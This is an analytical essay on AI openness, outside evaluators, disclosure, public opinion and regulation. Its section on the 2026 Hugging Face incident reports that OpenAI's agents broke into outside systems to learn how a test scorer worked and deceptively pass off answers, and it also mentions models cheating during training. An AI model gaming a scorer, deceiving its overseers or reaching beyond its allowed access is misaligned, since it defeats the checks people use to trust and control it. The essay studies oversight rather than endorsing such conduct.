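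Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he believed it would set off an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He has since concluded that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, so announcing a milestone would do little to intensify the race. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American labs are doing whether or not the American public knows. He thinks a serious slowdown would need international coordination, and that keeping the public uninformed doesn't help achieve it. He adds that he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power and had thought too simplistically about openness, as if the only alternative to secrecy were to publish the weights and code.

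His proposals begin with a public promise by chief executives not to train AGI in secret. Reporting rules would then make the promise hard to break. For example, once a lab's models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, the lab would have to publish its internal models' best results on every capability of interest. Labs would also give thousands of researchers monitored access, keep their safety cases up to date, and invite public comments. Employees could post criticisms of the safety cases without asking for approval.

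Kokotajlo claims that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to analysing safety cases, searching models for misalignment, and using the latest models for alignment research. The range is plausible as a headcount, since 10,000 researchers would be 250 times the size of a safety team of 40. But they would not necessarily find 250 times as many errors.

If a model has a hidden flaw and each examiner independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, a team of 40 has about a 4% chance of finding it, 400 people have a 33% chance, and 10,000 are almost certain to find it. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each examiner's chance and N is the number of examiners. The same formula produces the unilateralist's curse, except that here one success is enough to do good. Outsiders add nothing if the flaw is visible only in training records they can't see, and they add little if they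 all repeat tests the lab has already run.

### Leaks, misuse and false alarms

The same formula is an argument against openness wherever a single failure is enough to do harm. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking a secret or losing it to a thief. With six people, the annual chance of a leak is 0.06%, but with 10,000 it is 63%. It would therefore be reckless to give 10,000 people anything that would be disastrous in the wrong hands, which is why Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret.

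He thinks that project leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm of disclosing other things. He argues that foreign spies will learn most of them anyway, and that a safety case doesn't help a rival develop AI faster. This is convincing for safety arguments and test results, but less so for training methods, which could save a competitor months of work. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

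Misuse is possible even if the weights stay secret, because someone with access to a powerful model could ask it for help with a weapon. Kokotajlo's answer is to monitor researchers heavily, but monitoring can fail for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A programme for 10,000 outside researchers would need better controls. The gap also lasted eleven months despite the number of users, which suggests that many people can use a system without examining it for faults.

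A more ordinary problem is that false alarms take up the time of the people who have to check them. If 500 of the 10,000 researchers reported flaws that didn't exist, the ten who had found the real one would account for only about 2% of the reports. At half a day per report, checking them all would take 255 working days, or about six for each member of a 40-person team.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year were genuine, while about 20% were AI-generated junk. Yet later that year he praised a researcher whose AI-assisted search had led to dozens of real fixes. A lab could spend less time on bad reports by screening submissions with AI and giving priority to people with a good record. It would have to pay for that work,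 but six days per person is worth spending to find a dangerous flaw.

### The Hugging Face incident

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the AI failure with the best record so far of who noticed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports from OpenAI's post-mortem that the core of the attack ran from 8 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

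In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This may be literally true, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intruders on its own systems and gone public three days before OpenAI's alert. An outsider therefore noticed first, but only because it was the victim. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, nobody outside would have been able to raise the alarm.

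*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". That view is to be expected from someone whose business is built on sharing AI models, but the dates support him on detection.

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the summary reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At OpenAI's request, they focused on 7 to 13 July, although activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.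 They could not run the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it to its own researchers too.

The three people who examined the transcripts had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. They had to correct one AI summary that failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The raw records were not fully reliable either. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

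Even so, the outside team changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first written that all the evidence suggested the agents were fixated on finding the solution to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate. A company that believed the first explanation might guard the answers more closely, which would not stop agents from deceiving the scorer.

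The public learned a good deal from the 37 pages OpenAI published, the 91 from METR and Redwood, and the technical account Hugging Face had already released in July. OpenAI did not disclose the instructions it had given the agents. The outside team reported that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent. But OpenAI had chosen the investigators, the period they examined and how long they had, which are choices an airline doesn't make after a crash. The Decoder reported that in late July, a week after OpenAI's admission, METR had proposed a more systematic approach in which AI companies would log all such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

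### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could find a problem before it harms anyone. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them.

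METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

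Anthropic doesn't pay METR. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company to keep inviting it back. Critics quoted in the article still see possible conflicts of interest, point to the failings of the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation.

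The consulting firm Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

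OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The scope could matter more than the redactions, because an evaluator with a fixed assignment may be unable to follow an unexpected lead. The July investigation also had this weakness.

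METR's work at Anthropic shows what this access can add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

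The staff could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was defensible, but it made the result sound more reassuring than the company's own analysis did.

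In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An earlier review shows how the wider public can contribute evidence without trying to. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February report would probably not have convinced it that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model, by then widely available, could automate research in any key field. Public use can't provide this kind of evidence about a model that stays in-house.

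Other people cannot check or repeat much of METR's work at Anthropic, however, because they cannot see all the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported.

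In late November a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, and the company refused on 4 December. Writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

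Anthropic's argument does not easily answer Byrne's request. Publishing training secrets would reveal them to every competitor, but showing them to a committee in confidence would add only a limited number of people who might leak them. So far, the lab has shared the evidence with a few evaluators, but not with anyone who has the power to make the lab change course.

### What computer security has measured

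There are only a few cases of outside scrutiny in AI, but in software there are thousands of flaws with recorded dates of discovery, publication and repair. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used such records to show that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Vendors have a financial reason to respond to disclosure. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, found that a vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products.

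Publicity helps attackers as well. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks fell when vendors patched a flaw that the public already knew about, but spiked and then gradually declined when the flaw had been secret. The spike probably occurred because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users are slow to install it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) found that full public disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more targets than limited disclosure did, but did not change their total volume.

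Because publicity speeds up both repair and attack, many security researchers first report a flaw privately to the vendor, then publish it after a deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, according to *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022). An AI evaluator with a similar right to publish would have more influence than one whose host developer can keep requesting delays.

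Developers can fix a flaw quickly only if someone finds it. The programmer Eric Raymond (1999) took the optimistic view in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Anybody could read the code, but the flaw was in released versions for two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it in 2014. Durumeric, Li, Kasten and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that it had left 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites exposed. Although millions of people depended on OpenSSL, it had only one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations, and hardly anyone had the job of checking its code.

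Publicizing a flaw is a poor substitute for telling the people who can fix it. After the Heartbleed bug made headlines around the world, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on about 150,000 hosts that were still vulnerable and found that notifying their operators increased patching by nearly 50%.

Even motivated experts can miss a flaw for years. HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge, was a candidate for an American standard and had been through two years of open expert review. In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's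 *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Open review missed the attack for two years, but an outsider could still break HAWK before anyone deployed it because its designers had published it. The attack was also easy to act on, because other mathematicians could check it.

HAWK also suggests that the number of reviewers may come to matter less than their tools. If the best tool for finding flaws is an advanced AI that a few labs control, outside scrutiny depends partly on those labs. Hugging Face avoided this dependence in July by using its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack. Such models are some months behind the best ones, so they may not always be good enough.

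AI can also shorten the time between discovery and attack. In October 2026, researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), but word had leaked early, which took away much of the time that private reporting is supposed to allow for repairs. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,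 but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Unlike PHP's developers, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, so attackers can't exploit users who are slow to update. With open weights, the old version stays in circulation however quickly the developer publishes a better one.

Misalignment is harder to repair than a coding error. A software flaw usually has a definite location, and a programmer can test whether a patch removes it. OpenAI has patched most of the ways it has seen its models cheat on tasks during training, but it admits that some cheating still occurs. A lab that learns from outsiders that its model is deceptive may have no reliable fix and would have to restrict the model, retrain it or switch it off. Those options cost money and slow the lab down in a race with its competitors, and an evaluator without a veto can only recommend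 them.

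## How public concern forms and becomes rules

No lab has given its embedded evaluators a veto, but a law could. Supporters of a public awakening hope voters will bring about such laws. An accident or a striking new product draws attention to AI, people form opinions, they elect politicians who share those opinions, and the politicians write rules. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, at least half of adults have felt more concerned than excited about AI since 2023. Yet by December 2026 the main rules were a few state laws and a voluntary accord, and developers had written the most prominent plans for slowing AI.

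### Attention and accidents

Public concern can fade before it produces anything. *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay on the environmental movement by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem may be serious for years while only experts take an interest in it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which at first expects a quick solution. Enthusiasm drops as people learn what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and the news moves on to a newer problem. Downs thought the alarm was still worthwhile, because the agencies and programmes that governments create at its height usually survive it.

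He thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts only a minority, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful few, and it is not dramatic enough to hold public attention. Loss of control over AI meets at least the first two conditions. It has hurt hardly anyone so far, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults use chatbots. Electricity prices are different, because every household that pays more for power can see the harm on its bill.

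In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the accidents that can start such a cycle. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Birkland found that such events change policy mainly when an organised group is ready to use them. Earthquake scientists and engineers had proposals for safer building and promoted them after each disaster. No comparable group lobbied on hurricanes, and Congress responded to them mostly by discussing relief. A focusing event can also break a deadlock. After failing for about 15 years to agree on a comprehensive oil-spill law, Congress passed one in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska.

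The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits most of Birkland's definition, though it was a weak example. As Amodei points out, it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Those with detailed proposals ready were mostly developers and AI safety organisations. If Birkland is right, we should expect the rules that follow such an event to resemble those groups' plans, whatever the wider public wants.

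### What the polls measure

Public opinion about AI has been steadier than public attention to it. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Fourteen of those 15 percentage points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT became famous, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The main exception is adults under 30, whose concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

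This is consistent with Downs's cycle, which describes how much people think about a problem without prompting, whereas polls record what they think when asked. The wave of public worry that Amodei says peaked in 2023 and 2024 could therefore have passed with almost no change in people's opinions.

Other polls covered AI's dangers and how fast it is developing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) includes a question about human survival.

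| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
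| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | How fast AI is developing in the US | 64% too quickly, about 25% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same survey | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

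The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly differed between the two surveys on pace, one taken before the Hugging Face attack and one after. The comparison is rough, because different pollsters ran the surveys and Pew's figures include people who weren't sure. Quinnipiac's two polls are easier to compare. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Public concern seems to have stayed about the same over a summer of incidents that alarmed Washington.

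The 73% who were concerned about survival may include people who were somewhat concerned but consider extinction very unlikely, because the question was only whether AI "could potentially" threaten humanity. The 38% who were very concerned are probably a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously. The question about safety standards is more demanding because it mentions a drawback, slower development, though people who already think AI is moving too fast may not mind that much.

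Few Americans want to end AI development for good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

The polls are less clear about who should slow AI down. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and that about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. This distrust makes it harder to turn concern into law. Voters who distrust the companies have a reason to want a regulator, but if they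 also distrust the government, they may not support a politician who proposes one.

### Four different worries

People who tell pollsters they worry about AI may mean very different things. Jobs are the most common concern in these surveys. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Opposition to local data centres is even more common, at 76% of voters in the NBC and CBS exit polls of November 2026.

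Each worry calls for a different rule. A politician could answer the fear of unemployment with retraining or taxes, the fear of misuse with better safeguards on public chatbots, and the anger about data centres with zoning. None of these would require a lab to show that it can control a model it uses only in-house. When asked in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. But a government could satisfy much of the public's concern about AI without doing anything about the risk of losing control of it.

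Protest organisers have tried to bring the different worries together. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in early 2026. PauseAI, which has called for a pause in frontier development since 2023, organised it with Pull the Plug, a new British group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. About 300 people attended at the peak, making it Britain's largest AI protest, though small by London standards. The marchers' concerns included extinction, stolen artwork, corporate power and the water that data centres use. Such variety helps a movement grow but leaves it without an obvious first demand.

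Pull the Plug demands legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. In a citizens' assembly, residents, usually picked at random, hear evidence and deliberate before deciding. These assemblies would give the public a more informed voice than opinion polls do and shift decision-making power away from developers. By the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem, they would improve decisions only if members who had heard the evidence were right more often than wrong. Governments have rarely agreed to be bound by such assemblies. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a referendum and a constitutional change in 2018, but its recommendations were advisory. Transformer expects AI assemblies to struggle for influence in countries that lack even basic AI regulation.

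### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 47 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Lundry (2026) calculates in *Data Center Doldrums* that this side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters voted to overturn rezonings for a data centre, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

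These votes were more about particular places than about AI. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Restrictions on the ballot also did best when the question was specific. The restrictive side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres, compared with 51% in votes on procedural rules that never mentioned data centres.

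Estimates of how much AI affected the votes for Congress depend on how pollsters asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the AP's voter poll, only about a quarter called AI data centres crucial. In a national survey by TrueDot, 3% named data centres as the most important issue, ranking them 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an interest in a low number, but an experiment within it showed that much of the apparent influence came from a question that assumed some influence. TrueDot asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes.

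Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it that voters could see and vote against. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from exit polls in which a majority of voters called data centres a top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* says data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one. Lundry's account of what mattered most is more convincing. In the NBC poll, 90% of voters called government corruption an important factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harm from AI.

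The issue still helped some candidates, or at least did not hurt them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. They might have won anyway in a year when corruption and prices were the dominant issues. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so we can't tell how many people, if any, voted out of fear of losing control of AI.

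### Money against regulation, and for it

AI companies and investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Voters who followed the debate over AI rules in 2026 were therefore often hearing from two groups of developers and investors.

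The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation. His loss could still make other legislators hesitate before writing a similar law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

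Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by October the networks were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest exception was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's affiliates spent on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, most Republicans supported by either network lost in November, so their party may explain more of the losses than their donors do.

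### Three state laws

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two laws' main requirements.

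| Law | Takes effect | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar requirements and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits |

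These laws make it harder for a lab to hide an accident or quietly abandon its own safety policy. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. But none of the duties in the table limits how capable a model may be or how fast a lab may improve it. A developer could comply with all of them and still decide for itself what risk is acceptable.

Technical definitions can also weaken a law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model, but the smaller models may be exempt from the duties that apply to individual frontier models unless California changes the threshold.

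The California and New York laws both date from 2025, so the incidents of 2026 did not cause them. They came about two years after the earlier rise in public concern. Developers now want to shape future rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that, as Khan (2026) explains, would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules. This could extend the states' protections to the whole country, but it could also replace them with weaker ones if Congress bargained down the requirements and barred states from adding their own.

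### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly avoided binding rules. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts that President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI safety order on his first day in office and restored only part of it in June 2026, when he created a voluntary system of pre-release review. After the summer's incidents he chose an agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September.

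*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

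This is a sensible structure, but the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The text says the measures might one day become law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

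In Quinnipiac's poll, published the next day, 86% of respondents wanted to require independent safety standards even if that slowed AI, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The accord relied on those leaders to keep their own promises. Trump's vow on the day of the signing not to "stifle" AI also put him at odds with many of his own supporters, since 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. He could risk this partly because few voters seem to choose a candidate over this issue.

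### The developers' plans for pacing

The plans that would actually slow AI came from the companies that build it. In September Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
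3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Under Amodei's pacing plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

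In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep labs from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and it would pace frontier progress more generally. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which can then build the next generation even faster. The speed limits and pacing would go beyond the three state laws, which mainly govern what developers disclose and check. Amodei still rejects a pause because he considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and believes that companies can build AI safely.

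OpenAI replied with a way to measure the pace. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Labs could agree on a series of perplexity limits and promise not to go below each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone.

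On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build it than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss ignores the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Labs could also game it easily, and a limit on pretraining would push them to put more effort into that later stage.

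Ivanov's forum analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives some idea of how much the last problem matters. Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for frontier labs under a cap, progress would slow considerably but continue, with a year's worth taking about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, particularly if a cap led labs to concentrate on other methods.

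### Who should set the pace

Two companies were now negotiating over the technical measure that might govern the whole industry. Karpf had objected to this sort of arrangement in September. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic had not delayed its plans to sell shares to the public. He also thinks every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, which could revise any part that hindered it. He would rather have existing regulators hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

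Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators without that support would have the same skills as the lab's staff but a fraction of the pay, so many would eventually apply for jobs there. He finds them closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

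Some of this criticism is now weaker. METR takes no money from Anthropic, which cannot veto its conclusions, and Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and a law modelled on its existing practices would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. Karpf's doubts about leaving executives in charge also gained support on the day of the accord, when, as Basu relates, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

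A regulator would also find it hard to set the limit. Only a few organisations have the data needed to judge whether perplexity is a good limit, so the regulator would probably start from the developers' figures. It could still make the final decision, publish its reasons and punish companies that broke the rules. Amodei's second step would need the government anyway, since some useful forms of coordination between companies are, he says, legally difficult. Competition law, for instance, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output.

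### Why the turn came in 2026

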